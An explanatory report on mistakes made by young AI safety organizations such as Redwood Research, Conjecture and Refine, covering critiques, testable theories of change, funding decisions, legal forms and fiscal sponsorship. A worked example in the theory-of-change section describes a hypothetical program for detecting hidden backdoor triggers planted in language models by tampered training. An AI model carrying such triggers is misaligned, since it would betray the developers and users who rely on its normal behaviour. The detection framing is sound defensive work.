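# Early mistakes in AI safety organizations founded since 2021

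## What these organizations are and how their mistakes are known

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Alignment is the task of making a system pursue the intended goals. Until about 2021, a handful of institutes, university groups and teams inside AI companies did most AI safety work. Since then, founders have started many small organizations, several of which have shrunk, changed direction or closed within a few years.

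Some of these organizations are research nonprofits. Redwood Research, which started in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2021, runs experiments on language models and is funded by grants. Others are for-profit startups that raise money from investors and hope to sell products alongside their research. Conjecture, which has operated in London since late 2021, is one of these. Policy advocates try to change laws or public opinion. PauseAI, which began in 2023, holds protests and hands out leaflets calling for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems. Incubators and training programs produce researchers and new organizations. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, began in late 2021, and Refine, an incubator that Adam Shimi ran at Conjecture, began in 2022. These categories overlap a good deal. Redwood has also run bootcamps and a large shared office called Constellation,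 and Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, spends much of his time talking to policymakers and journalists.

Philanthropists fund most of the nonprofits, but few give on a large scale. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the crypto exchange FTX, was briefly a large funder too, until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), Redwood had received just over $21 million by spring 2023, of which $20 million (about 94%) came from Coefficient Giving and $1.27 million from a smaller donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A further $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund never arrived. Conjecture took roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from technology investors such as Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, and the brothers who founded the payments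 company Stripe.

Many of the donors and staff come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good, so founders, funders and critics often know one another and sometimes share an office.

### Terms

A *theory of change* is the chain of steps by which an organization expects its work to reduce risk from AI. For example, an organization might expect to find a way to detect lying in language models, which AI companies would then adopt, so that fewer dangerous systems go into use. A *research direction* is the problem an organization's researchers work on and the approach they take. A *pivot* is a change of research direction or of the organization's main activity.

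Projects without a legal entity often work through a *fiscal sponsor*, an established entity that receives money and employs staff for them. Conjecture did this for MATS in London when it was barely two years old. Some donors give *restricted funds*, which the recipient may spend only on a stated purpose. *Net burn* is monthly spending minus monthly income, and *runway* is the number of months an organization can keep operating on the money it is free to spend. Suppose a group has $1.2 million in the bank, spends $110,000 a month and takes in $10,000. Its net burn is $100,000, so its runway is 12 months if it can spend the whole balance, but eight months if $400,000 is restricted to a conference two years away.

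A *clawback* is a bankruptcy estate's demand that recipients return money paid out before the bankruptcy. Grantees of the FTX Future Fund had to consider this risk once the exchange failed. A *work trial* is a paid period of real work, lasting days to months, before a permanent job offer. A *post-mortem* is a written account, usually by insiders, of why a project failed or closed.

### Where the evidence comes from

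No public register records which organizations started, what they planned and how they ended, so outsiders have to piece this together from founders' retrospectives, accounts by departing staff, outside critiques and occasional remarks by funders.

Founders know things that nobody else does, especially what they believed when they made a decision. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, talked with Greenblatt for nearly four hours and was glad to have much of Redwood's history on public record. But founders describe their decisions after learning how they turned out, and hindsight can make a failed choice look foolish from the start or a lucky one look planned. Founders also choose which faults to admit, and outsiders may see different ones. In its own retrospective, Conjecture concluded that it had spent too much effort making its posts polished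 and accessible, while outside critics found many of the same posts hard to follow.

Departing staff have experienced an organization's management directly, but few write about it under their own names, because the field is small and their next employer probably knows the last one. Most of what they say therefore reaches the public second-hand. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* draws on conversations with current and former Redwood staff and leaves out some details to protect them. Readers of such a text cannot tell whether several complaints describe separate events or one event that several people heard about. First-hand accounts can also change. In the discussion that followed, one person described getting an automated email from Redwood and then no answer when they asked several staff whether their job was over. After talking with Shlegeris, they added that it seemed to have been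 a communication problem.

The best-known outside critiques come from Omega, an anonymous account that published long assessments of Redwood in March 2023 and of Conjecture that June. It covered organizations with more than $10 million a year in funding. Two technical researchers, one with more than four years in the field and one junior, wrote the Redwood assessment with others who knew the Bay Area community well. They thought signing it would be professionally unwise, and warned readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. They sent Redwood a draft and made corrections. They wrote it because criticism of these organizations mostly circulated in private conversations, which newcomers choosing a job did not hear.

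Anonymity protected the critics but left readers unable to vet them. One reader demanded that the group disclose its funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest, and proposed that a small trusted panel check them in confidence. The reader posted from what looked like a throwaway account, which another commenter took as a sign of how much people feared the consequences of criticizing. Conjecture's leadership called the assessment of their company a "hit piece" and objected that references to private conversations left them nothing specific to answer. They also alleged that most of it drew on confidential discussions with people who advised the FTX Future Fund on grants. The critics denied this and said that more than 90% of it rested on public information and their own impressions, but outsiders cannot determine which account is right.

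The series then stalled. Omega announced a critique of Anthropic as the next one, and a reader later regretted that the series had not continued. One of the writers had found the reception harsher than expected, and said it was hard to recruit people for unpaid, anonymous work that attracts so much pushback. Another reader, replying to Omega in *Omega's Shortform*, disagreed "quite strongly" with both assessments but offered to help with future ones, because the collapse of FTX had made the reader want more people to examine organizations in the field.

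Funders see plans and budgets that critics don't. They also have a stake, since a funder who calls a grantee's early growth a mistake is usually criticizing its own grant. A co-chief executive of Coefficient Giving sat on Redwood's board, and many of the grantmaker's staff worked in Constellation. The critics worried that these ties would prevent an unbiased evaluation, while a commenter replied that a board seat for a major funder is ordinary, responsible oversight. Smaller funders can have few independent judgments to rely on. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, publicly asked the anonymous critics what they thought of Apollo Research, then a very new organization, while deciding whether to fund it.

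Organizations that closed quietly have left almost nothing to read, so the record leans toward groups that were big enough to attract critics or whose founders like to write. The $10 million threshold adds to this bias, because few young organizations reach it.

The other gap is the lack of a comparison group. To learn whether fast hiring harms a young research organization, one would need a list of organizations that hired fast and did well, and nobody has assembled one. Critics' comparisons depend heavily on what they pick. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* compares Redwood's best paper with work by two independent researchers and by two doctoral students, and calls these examples "cherry-picked" from the best that academia and independent research had to offer. It also says that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of CHAI, an alignment group at the University of California, Berkeley,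 but less than 3.5 times the output. The two groups had about the same number of researchers working on the most extreme risks, and Redwood compares better on that basis.

### Telling a mistake from a bet that failed

Most research fails, and AI safety research probably fails more often than most. A bad result is therefore weak evidence of a bad decision. Three questions help in judging the decision itself: was it poor given what people knew at the time, was cheaper evidence available before the money was spent, and did others warn against it?

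An invented nonprofit has $2 million, four researchers and a method meant to detect deception from a language model's internal activity. The founders think the method has a one in five chance of working on large models. In April they hire eight more researchers at $200,000 a year each. By the end of November the method has failed on every large model, and the founders lay off the eight new researchers, who have cost about $1.07 million.

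The choice of method seems reasonable, since a one-in-five chance at a useful tool is worth some money and the founders had been honest about the odds. The hiring is harder to defend. Two of the original four could first have tried the method on one large, openly available model in six weeks, for about $46,000 in salaries. The founders expected the method to fail four times in five. If the trial would have exposed only half of those failures, it had a 40% chance of sparing them the cost of hiring, an average saving of about $430,000. Skipping a trial that would have cost roughly a ninth of that was a mistake, and would have been one even if the method had worked.

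Small changes to the facts would change the verdict. If the method's failure shows only after twelve people have worked on it for most of a year, no cheap trial could have revealed it, and the founders had to hire to find out. A trial also delays the work, and founders who expect dangerous AI within a few years may value six weeks very highly. In this case, though, they would have to value them at more than about $380,000 to justify skipping the trial.

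Warnings need the most care, because almost every unusual project has drawn some. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, recalled that people had told him to drop many of the projects that later became his most successful. A warning should count if it came before the decision and gave a reason the founders could have checked. For example, an early warning that a method had failed on larger models would count if it included the results, but general doubt about the field would not. Applying these standards to a real organization requires documents from before the outcome, such as grant applications, budgets and internal memos, which organizations rarely publish.

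### The objection from high-risk research

More broadly, Steinhardt worried that the Redwood critique judged research output in a way that would make any ambitious program look bad, especially early on. A commenter made the same point about Conjecture, which was pursuing what funders call a hits-based strategy, trying many long shots and counting on a rare success to make up for the rest. The commenter argued that critics who punish such a group for the results of its first two years push everyone toward small, safe projects.

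An organization's early output is some evidence of its quality, and how much depends on the number of real attempts it has made. A strong organization might have a 10% chance of a major result from each project, and a weak one a 2% chance. After three projects, the strong one would have no major results 73% of the time and the weak one 94% of the time. Having none is only 1.3 times as likely for the weak organization, so it is very little evidence of weakness. After eleven projects the figures are 31% and 80%, a ratio of about 2.6.

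In the critics' reply, Omega wrote that they had nothing against hits-based research in general, but that $10 million and a team of twenty was near the upper end of what it would back on speculation alone. At a generous $300,000 per person per year, $10 million would fund about 33 researcher-years, or eleven year-long projects of three people each. The critics also wanted the cost of the misses counted along with the hits, and they expected a well-run speculative project to produce something useful even if it failed, ideally a rigorous negative result that keeps others from repeating the attempt. They asked how anyone was supposed to evaluate an organization if not by its output.

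The commenter answered that an organization could be judged by its process. The theory team at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, had so far produced mainly ways of framing problems, but the commenter trusted it because its way of working made sense. Omega replied that this team had only three people and was led by Paul Christiano, who had produced major results before he founded the center. If it had had ten times the staff and spent close to $10 million, Omega argued, it would have been a disappointment, as Conjecture was. The commenter thought this contrast was exaggerated, estimating that only about eight people at Conjecture had worked on its public research.

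The objection seems right about verdicts on a young group's research quality, which rest on few attempts and a good deal of taste. It applies much less to criticism of particular decisions, such as hiring before having a first result or skipping the existing literature, because those can be poor whatever the research later yields. On Redwood, the two sides ended up closer than they began. Steinhardt thought the group's first large project, which tried to train a language model never to describe injuries, had been worth attempting, but that the group took too long to see that the approach was not working. The critics then clarified, in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, that the choice of problem had not been their main concern either.

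## Writing a theory of change that can be tested

Before they spend the money, founders can settle some of these arguments by writing into their theory of change what they expect to happen and what would show that they were wrong. Most organizations have a theory of change, if only as a sentence on a website, but it can be too vague for anyone to notice if it failed.

A testable theory of change states what the organization will make, who will use it, what those people will then do differently, and why that makes a disaster less likely. The plan fails if any of these claims is false, so each needs an observation that would count against it and a date for checking. Without a date, founders can go on believing that the result is a few months off. The date should also fall while the organization still has enough money to try something else.

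### Rewriting a vague statement

A group working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, might easily write on its website that "we advance understanding of neural networks to make AI safe". Almost any interpretability paper advances understanding, so the group could hardly fail at the first half. The second half leaves out everyone who would have to act on the paper.

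Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the company's first eight months, proposed a stricter measure. They looked for "new affordances", meaning concrete things that a discovery lets people do for the first time. They admitted that their main interpretability result had so far offered practically none.

Suppose a group of five has $1.5 million, enough for 18 months from January, and asks how anyone could use its understanding. It decides that an AI developer could check models for hidden triggers, which are phrases that make a model abandon its normal behavior because someone tampered with its training. The group then writes its plan link by link.

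| Link | Claim | What would count against it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | We will write a program that examines a language model and reports whether it has a hidden trigger | The program is right about fewer than 15 of 20 test models | End of June |
| User | The teams that test models before release at two developers, whom the plan names, will run it | Neither team has run it on a model of its own | End of September |
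| Changed action | A team that gets a warning will hold the model back until someone has explained it | Neither developer has made the check part of its release procedure | End of the following March |
| Lower risk | The program will catch dangerous triggers that the developers' existing tests miss | The existing tests find every planted trigger that the program finds | End of the following March |

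To test the output, the group needs an outsider to toss a coin for each of the 20 models and plant a trigger in those that come up heads. A program that guessed would reach the pass mark of 15 correct only about 2% of the time. If the group prepared the models itself, it would probably plant the kind of trigger that its program finds most easily.

The founders can check the user link in the first week by calling both teams and asking whether they would run such a program and what might stop them. They may learn that neither company lets outside software access an unreleased model. A polite "sounds interesting" is weak evidence, so the test in the table is whether a team has run the program.

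The last link is the hardest to observe, because nobody can count the disasters that a program prevented. Comparing the program with existing tests is only a substitute for that count. It leaves open whether hidden triggers are a likely enough route to catastrophe to deserve $1.5 million, which the founders can't settle by any deadline. They should state this as an assumption and give their reasons, so that readers can see where they disagree.

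The group also needs a rule for stopping. If the program fails in June, the group will drop it and take no more than a month to choose something else, which leaves 11 months of money. The founders can now replace their vague sentence with "By June we will have a program that detects hidden triggers. By next March two developers will hold back any model that fails it. If the program gets fewer than 15 of 20 test models right, we will stop." This version is less inspiring, and the founders may have to admit by July that their plan failed.

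Exploratory research fits the format less well. Replying to Leahy and colleagues, Alex Flint described alignment research as a long slog and said that most people who made real progress had stared at the problem for a long time. A theorist doing this kind of work can't promise a program by a set date. But the plan can treat other researchers as the users and name two or three who should adopt the idea, or drop a rival one, within a year. If the founders can't think of anyone who would change course because of the work, that is also useful to know.

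### Signs of a vague plan

A missing user is the easiest sign to spot that a theory of change can't be tested. "Policymakers" and "the field" are too broad to count as users, because they don't identify anyone the organization could ask whether they want its work.

Another sign is a plan that counts activity as impact. Papers, workshops and followers are easy to count, so a tired team is tempted to rely on them. Leahy and colleagues warned that people easily measure progress by effort, and they described their own impressive engineering work as a means to alignment research, not as progress in itself. *The grant decision boundary* lists lightly fictionalized borderline applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports many small AI safety projects. One applicant, a community-building project in Southeast Asia, had grown from 20 to more than 250 active members and run ten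 workshops with 85% satisfaction. These numbers are good evidence that the organizers are competent and that people like the events, but weak evidence that any member went on to do useful safety work. Impact is even harder for advocates to show, because many people try to influence the same law. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, had trouble showing what its work had changed.

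Some plans last through every disappointment because the founders restate the goal each time. Suppose the trigger program fails and the group announces that it had wanted to learn how triggers form. When that study stalls, the group says that its main purpose was to train young researchers. Either change might be sensible, and organizations often should change their goals, but this group never judges whether it met any of them. It helps to keep dated copies of the plan and to judge the old goal in writing before adopting a new one.

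The last sign is that the founders have no condition for stopping. A donor can ask them what result would make them quit. If the only honest answer is "running out of money", the donors are deciding when the project ends, usually with less information than the founders have.

### Refine, an aim specific enough to miss

Training programs such as MATS mostly placed newcomers under an established researcher to work on that researcher's ideas. With Refine, Shimi wanted new researchers with their own agendas, radically different from the existing ones. They would work on conceptual alignment, which proceeds mainly by theory and argument. Five participants joined the three-month program in London, for which Conjecture had offered travel, housing and about $3,000 a month. Shimi planned to spend the first month on the alignment problem and how others had approached it, and the other two on proposing,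 testing and discarding new ideas.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi wrote that none of the five had met the target. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment directly.

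Shimi was happy with much else about Refine. The five participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, and all of them said they would highly recommend the program. Several established researchers thought the participants understood the alignment problem deeply by the end, although Shimi noted that he had also received negative feedback and that some of the five had already been working on alignment. Leahy and colleagues had written a day earlier that Refine had done more to bring people into the field than to produce research.

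If Refine had aimed only to support new alignment researchers, the same outcomes would have looked like a success. Because its stated aim was more specific, Shimi could check whether each of the five participants had a radically different agenda, and he knew which causes to look for. He had advertised in the online spaces of effective altruists and rationalists, overlapping communities with a strong interest in AI, so he had no chance of attracting a linguist or a sociologist. He thought he should have selected more strongly for people ready to work alone on their own ideas. Much of the program had also gone into discussing a couple of conceptual frameworks and giving feedback, but participants first needed an overview of existing work and practice finding flaws in it.

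Shimi asked whether the target had been right only after he had scored the program, and he came to doubt it. He argued that training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what needs doing, to the next generation. That could be a good bet if dangerous AI were far off, or if he had no plan of his own, but he thought he had one. He doubted the link between new research agendas and lower risk, which the program could not have tested in three months anyway. He did not plan a second cohort, partly because MATS and other programs were already growing.

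Refine's aim was still an imperfect test. "Radically different" is a matter of taste, so whether the program succeeded depends on Shimi's own judgment. The announcement also didn't set how many successes would be enough. And five attempts, like a young group's first few projects, are too few to show much. An excellent program in which each attempt had a one in ten chance of producing a truly new agenda would still produce none 59% of the time. A commenter who had discussed the program with Shimi thought his measure harsh for this sort of reason, and expected that most successes would be variations on existing approaches even if the organizers did everything right. The announcement had also named a milder goal, a research idea promising enough to fund for another six months, which the two participants who were pursuing their own ideas may well have met.

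### A rough cost-effectiveness estimate

Some funders also want founders to estimate the probability that each link holds. For the trigger program, the founders might guess a 30% chance that it works, a 40% chance that a developer then adopts it, and a 25% chance that the developer acts on a warning when it matters. The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of these, 3%. If it does hold, the founders suppose, the probability of an AI catastrophe falls by one in 10,000, or one basis point. The project would then reduce the risk by an expected 0.03 basis points for $1.5 million, which is $50 million per basis point.

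If the last guess was ten times too high, and a working program would lower the risk by only one in 100,000, the price rises to $500 million per basis point. For a funder willing to pay up to $100 million, this change alone turns an attractive project into a poor one, and nothing the group could observe in 18 months would show which figure was closer. A 4% chance of adoption instead of 40% would raise the price just as much, but the founders can learn about adoption by calling the developers.

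Estimates of an organization's impact can be uncertain by a factor of ten. One evaluator estimated the value of GovAI, which researches how to govern AI. The result depended heavily on a 5% improvement credited to GovAI for having people in positions to carry out safety strategies, and the main evidence was that Allan Dafoe held a senior strategy post at DeepMind. The evaluator called the method very crude and could imagine a better estimate anywhere from below 0.5% to above 5%, but still thought the number was meaningful.

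Comparisons between similar projects are more reliable. Suppose the group could instead build the program jointly with one developer for the same money, with a 25% chance that it works and an 80% chance that the developer adopts it. The chain would then hold 5% of the time, and a basis point would cost $30 million. If the guess about catastrophe is ten times too high, a basis point costs $500 million through the original project and $300 million through the joint one. The joint project is still better, because both estimates share the same error. This doesn't work if the alternative is a campaign for a new law, which would need its own guess about catastrophe.

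### The dispute over invented numbers

Ronak Mehta, who founded Coordinal Research, a startup that tried to automate AI safety research, came to regret refusing to estimate how many basis points of catastrophic risk its work might remove. Mehta had thought such calculations silly for alignment work and expected intelligent funders to see the argument without them, but they did not. After winding the project down in 2026, Mehta blamed ego for the refusal and concluded that it would probably have been better to make up the numbers.

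A commenter hoped that Mehta would not keep this lesson. The commenter saw a good reason to refuse, unrelated to ego: "made-up numbers are arbitrary", and nobody has grounds to think them precise enough to guide a decision, or at least to guide it as much as people let them. Mehta replied that the regret was largely about fundraising, because one potential funder had passed on the project over this refusal. Mehta had some sympathy for that funder, who needed some way to weigh costs against benefits, and thought the exercise could improve a founder's judgment even when its result was too imprecise to act on. The restated lesson was that the compromise would have been worth making to get the money.

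Effective altruist donors have argued for years about whether rough estimates are better than none, mostly over causes other than AI safety. *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade-offs*, an essay prompted by a donation to a shrimp welfare charity, holds that they are, because people who refuse to estimate often end up counting something as zero without admitting it. One reader answered that many quantified analyses are gut feelings with numbers attached, and another replied that the numbers at least make gut feelings easier to criticize. A critic of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, argued that a bad quantitative model is often worse than none because it looks rigorous.

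In the trigger example, the commenter is right about the total, which moved from $50 million to $500 million because of one guess that nobody can check. But by writing the inputs down, the founders learned that they should call the developers before writing any code, and that the joint project was probably better. Both lessons are useful whatever the total is. A funder who uses the total as a pass mark mostly rewards applicants willing to write the largest number. It would be more useful to ask founders for their inputs, with a range for each, and which ones they have tried to check.

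### Why funders turn plans down

Funders rarely explain individual rejections in public, but a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund once described the usual reasons. Apart from obvious misfits, the manager mostly rejected projects out of doubt that they would be valuable enough even if they succeeded, and less often out of doubt that the applicant could carry them out.

In most of the specific examples, one step of the plan would not lead to the next. Some applicants wanted to answer a question that the manager thought unimportant, or planned to study a good question by an unpromising method. Others proposed a solution that, in the manager's view, did not address the real obstacle. Still others wanted to write for a particular audience that the manager expected to dislike the result. This last group had named a user but still failed, because they had apparently not found out whether the user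 wanted the work.

A clear plan does not guarantee funding. In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published fictionalized versions of promising applications that it had narrowly turned down for lack of funds. One applicant wanted $30,000 for a report that would persuade investors in technology firms and chipmakers to press those companies for safer practices. This plan specifies an output, who would use it and what they would do differently. Another applicant wanted $40,000 to explore AI governance for six months, hoping to talk to more than 50 professionals and apply for several jobs. That plan is mostly a list of activities, yet it also narrowly missed being funded.

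The fund may have judged the second application mainly as a bet on a person. The manager who listed the reasons for refusal thought that paying a capable newcomer to test their fit for the field was a very good use of money. The bar was lower than for established research, but the proposal still had to make sense and show an understanding of the topic. Applications also fail for reasons unrelated to the plan. A mediocre result from an earlier grant was perhaps the most common reason on another list from the fund. In April 2026 Coefficient Giving turned down Coordinal's proposed budget because the team had too little research experience.

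The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose team had earlier made grants through the Long-Term Future Fund, puts theory of change first among its criteria. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, fund managers are most excited by applicants with a concrete picture of how their work reduces risk, but will support a vaguer case if they think the project is good enough. One manager writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5, others add their scores, and the fund approves it if the average passes a threshold, probably 2.5 to 3. A plan that only one reader can follow seems likely to do badly under this system. One critic has complained that the major funders use no written scoring rubrics and judge most AI governance applications informally and subjectively. If that is right, a founder cannot know in advance how much a clear plan will count.

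Other funders help applicants improve their plans. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. It judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants sharpen their theories of change. About seven in eight applicants did not get this help, so their first draft had to be good enough.

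Readers of these drafts are also short of time. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but only a tiny number of advisers can vet the proposals. For one new program, Coefficient Giving asks applicants for a short expression of interest, which it may share with more than 20 other philanthropists if the applicant agrees. Most of those philanthropists will probably read it without the founder there to explain who is supposed to use the work.

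## Setting up the legal entity, accounts and policies

An organization's legal form can make it ineligible for a grant. In 2025 Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for Coordinal Research as a for-profit company. The fund doesn't support for-profits. Two weeks before the decision they told the fund that they were becoming a nonprofit, but it considered the change too big to assess in that round, so they would have had to reapply in the next one. Thibodeau, who posts as jacquesthibs, had found no mention of this rule online and published it for other founders.

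When Coordinal received its first investment of $125,000, its founders were still unsure whether to be a nonprofit or a company, which delayed their use of the money. Mehta eventually tired of the debate and spent a day registering a for-profit corporation in Delaware through an online service. Registration is quick, but deciding who will pay for the work can take months, and founders who postpone that decision tend to realize they need to make it when the first real offer arrives.

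### Choosing a legal form

Most American research groups become a 501(c)(3), a nonprofit that the IRS recognizes as a charity. A 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" nonprofit, suits advocacy. A public-benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh the public benefit named in its charter against shareholders' interests. A group can also postpone the choice by working through a fiscal sponsor.

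| Form | Cost and speed | Who can give or invest | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 501(c)(3) | $600 for the full application, plus state fees; often about six months | Donors can deduct gifts from their taxes; most foundations can give; no investors | Limited; no election campaigning |
| US 501(c)(4) | A short notice to the IRS; can start almost at once | Donors get no deduction; foundations face extra paperwork; no investors | No cap if it serves the group's purpose |
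| UK charity | No registration fee; usually months | Donors get tax relief; no investors | May campaign to further its charitable purpose, but can't exist mainly to change the law or support a party |
| For-profit or public-benefit company | A few hundred dollars; often days | Investors and customers; some grantmakers refuse | No charity limits |
| Fiscal sponsor | Usually 5–10% of income; faster than a new charity | Anyone who can give to the sponsor; no investors | Counts toward the sponsor's limit |

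The charity application takes longest. As of January 2026, the IRS decided 80% of full applications within 191 days, according to Nonprofit Issues' *How do we acknowledge gifts when IRS hasn’t recognized name change?*. A founder who applies only after winning a grant may wait more than half a year for the status the funder requires. The IRS sometimes expedites an application if losing a pending grant would threaten the group's ability to operate, according to its *Applying for exemption*. Groups that expect to receive no more than $50,000 a year can often use a shorter form, and approval is retroactive to the date of formation if they apply within 27 months. A 501(c)(4) can skip formal recognition, according to *How Long Does It Take to Get 501(c)(3) Status?*, a guide from Inc Authority, which sells incorporation services.

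Lobbying limits matter most to groups that exist to change laws, such as the Center for AI Policy. By default, a 501(c)(3) may not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities, and no rule defines exactly how much is substantial. A public charity can choose a numerical test instead. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, it may then spend 20% of its first $500,000 of charitable spending on lobbying and 15% of the next $500,000. Political Law Briefing (2026) lists the remaining rates as 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of anything above that, with total lobbying capped at $1 million. No more than a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators.

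Under the IRS expenditure test, a charity that spends $1.2 million a year can spend up to $195,000 of it on lobbying, including at most $48,750 on grassroots lobbying. If it spent $250,000, all on direct lobbying of legislators, it would owe a 25% tax on the extra $55,000, or $13,750. A charity that regularly exceeds the limit can lose its exemption. A group can choose this test at any time by filing a one-page form. A group that puts this off may not notice the problem until someone challenges its lobbying and it has to argue about whether the lobbying was "substantial".

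Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* argues for starting a company. Companies can sell shares, reinvest their revenue and offer staff a stake. They also learn within days whether customers want something, while a nonprofit may wait three to 12 months between funding rounds. Manifund, itself a nonprofit that charges a 5% fee on donations, would still leave basic research, public advocacy and the monitoring of AI companies mostly to nonprofits. Organizations that monitor AI companies shouldn't take money from them.

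The obvious drawback of founding a company instead of a charity is that donors lose the tax deduction. At the same after-tax cost, a donor who pays 37% tax can give a charity 59% more than a company. Manifund considers this small compared with the chance of growth, and gives the example of a company that gains an extra 10% chance of becoming ten times as large. That would raise its expected size by 90%, which outweighs the charity's 59% advantage. The charity does better if the extra chance is below about 6.5%, and few founders could tell 5% from 10%. The calculation also measures only size, and a company can grow tenfold by selling something that does little for safety.

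Investors may push a company away from its mission. Manifund admits that a public-benefit charter gives the mission little legal protection, though it helps somewhat against investor pressure. *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org?* treats a company mainly as a fallback for founders whom the few large funders have turned down, and urges them to spend a lot of time protecting the original goal. A critic of Manifund's argument expected a coming wave of donations to make grants faster and larger, which would remove much of the nonprofit's disadvantage. Founders can change the structure later. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and Elicit, which makes AI research tools, both began as nonprofits and later set up for-profit companies, citing the ability to scale.

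### Working through a fiscal sponsor

Suppose a three-person group with no legal entity wins a $300,000 grant. It signs an agreement with a fiscal sponsor, and the funder pays the sponsor. The sponsor keeps a fee, say 7% or $21,000, and holds the remaining $279,000 for the project. It employs the three researchers, signs their contracts, runs payroll, applies for any work visas, keeps the books and files the tax return. The founders choose the research and ask the sponsor to approve their spending. If they later set up their own charity, the sponsor can transfer the remaining money, contracts and equipment to it.

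This is the common full-service arrangement. In another arrangement, the project has its own legal entity and the sponsor passes donations on to it as grants, so the project does more of its own administration and bears more of the legal risk.

*How to accelerate your new EA organization*, by a member of the sponsorship team at the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities, says sponsors typically charge 6–10%. Ashgro, which sponsors AI safety projects, charges about 5–10%. Sponsorship suits small and new groups best, because at 7% a project with $3 million would pay $210,000, enough to hire its own operations staff.

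Founders also give up some control, because the sponsor is legally responsible for everything the project does and has good reason to be cautious about hiring, travel and spending. Most American sponsors are charities and cannot support a for-profit venture. A group that hopes to sell a product within a year should ask about this before signing.

Some sponsors were very young. By November 2022, eight months after it formed, Conjecture was sponsoring MATS in London, then called SERI MATS, and ARENA, a program that teaches technical skills for alignment research. Conjecture called this a bright spot in a disappointing year. But it had only recently stabilized its own operations, and as a startup it could not offer the tax advantages of a charity. Anyone who hires staff through such a sponsor also depends on the sponsor's finances.

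### When the sponsor withdraws

Rethink Charity wound down its sponsorship program in 2022 because it believed that other sponsors could do the job as well for a similar price. In December 2023, Effective Ventures, a much larger sponsor with British and American charities, announced that all its sponsored projects would become independent. These included the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income.

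Effective Ventures' *EV updates* gave two main reasons for separating its projects. Many were well established and would do better with structures of their own, and events since the collapse of FTX had shown the drawbacks of keeping them together. Effective Ventures had just agreed to pay the FTX bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. One observer had pointed out that trouble at one project could damage the others, and that some projects took far more legal risk than others. The observer still favored fiscal sponsorship, but thought it should come from an organization whose main job was sponsorship.

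Effective Ventures expected the separation to take one to two years. 80,000 Hours finished in spring 2025 and now consists of two British entities with separate boards (80,000 Hours, 2025). A nonprofit company runs the website, podcast, job board and advising, while a registered charity takes donations and owns the intellectual property. Giving What We Can also set up its own entities. EA Funds, a funder that includes the Long-Term Future Fund, chose to leave together with CEA as a single organization. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025) gave a target date of 1 July 2025 and reported that Effective Ventures was winding down.

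These projects had paid staff, reputations and more than a year's notice. A three-person group might have none of these, and leaving a sponsor takes a lot of work. Sentient Futures, which works on AI and animals, left its parent organization, Hive, after about a year and a half. *What We Learned Spinning Out a Project (From Hive to Sentient Futures)*, written by a member of the team, reports that the process took around nine months, though the team had chosen a gentle pace and thought it could be done in three to five. The new organization needed its own bank account, tax-exempt status, insurance, email and project software. Some funders could not tell whether the two groups were still the same organization.

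The field now has several alternative sponsors. In 2023, Rethink Priorities sponsored Apollo Research and Epoch, which studies trends in AI. SparkWell, a program of the nonprofit Anti Entropy, sponsors projects for six, 12 or 24 months and prepares them for independence from the start. According to *Announcing SparkWell*, it charges 7% and has enrolled AI Safety Brazil on the 24-month track. A project that loses its sponsor can probably find another, but before signing with any sponsor it should get written answers about notice, unspent money, and who owns the name, website and data, because it will have little bargaining power if it waits until the sponsor is closing.

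### From the board to work visas

**Board and decision rights.** A young group can run for months without a real board because the founders agree on most things. The lack of one becomes a problem at the first serious disagreement, or when a funder asks who could remove the chief executive. *I started an AI safety research org* describes how the founder of Formation Research, a small AI safety nonprofit, asked several trusted people to act as unofficial trustees, meeting for an hour each quarter and occasionally reviewing documents. Some of them later became official trustees or advisers. This arrangement gives a solo founder early advice, but unofficial trustees can't overrule anybody. Founders still have to write down who may spend money, sign contracts, and hire or dismiss people.

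American charities that rely heavily on one funder can also lose their public charity status later. The IRS generally treats a new charity as publicly supported for its first five years and then examines where its money came from. Most of a very large gift from one private foundation counts as private support. A charity that fails the test becomes a private foundation, which faces stricter rules and cannot use the numerical lobbying test. A founder who first looks at this in year five has little time to find other donors.

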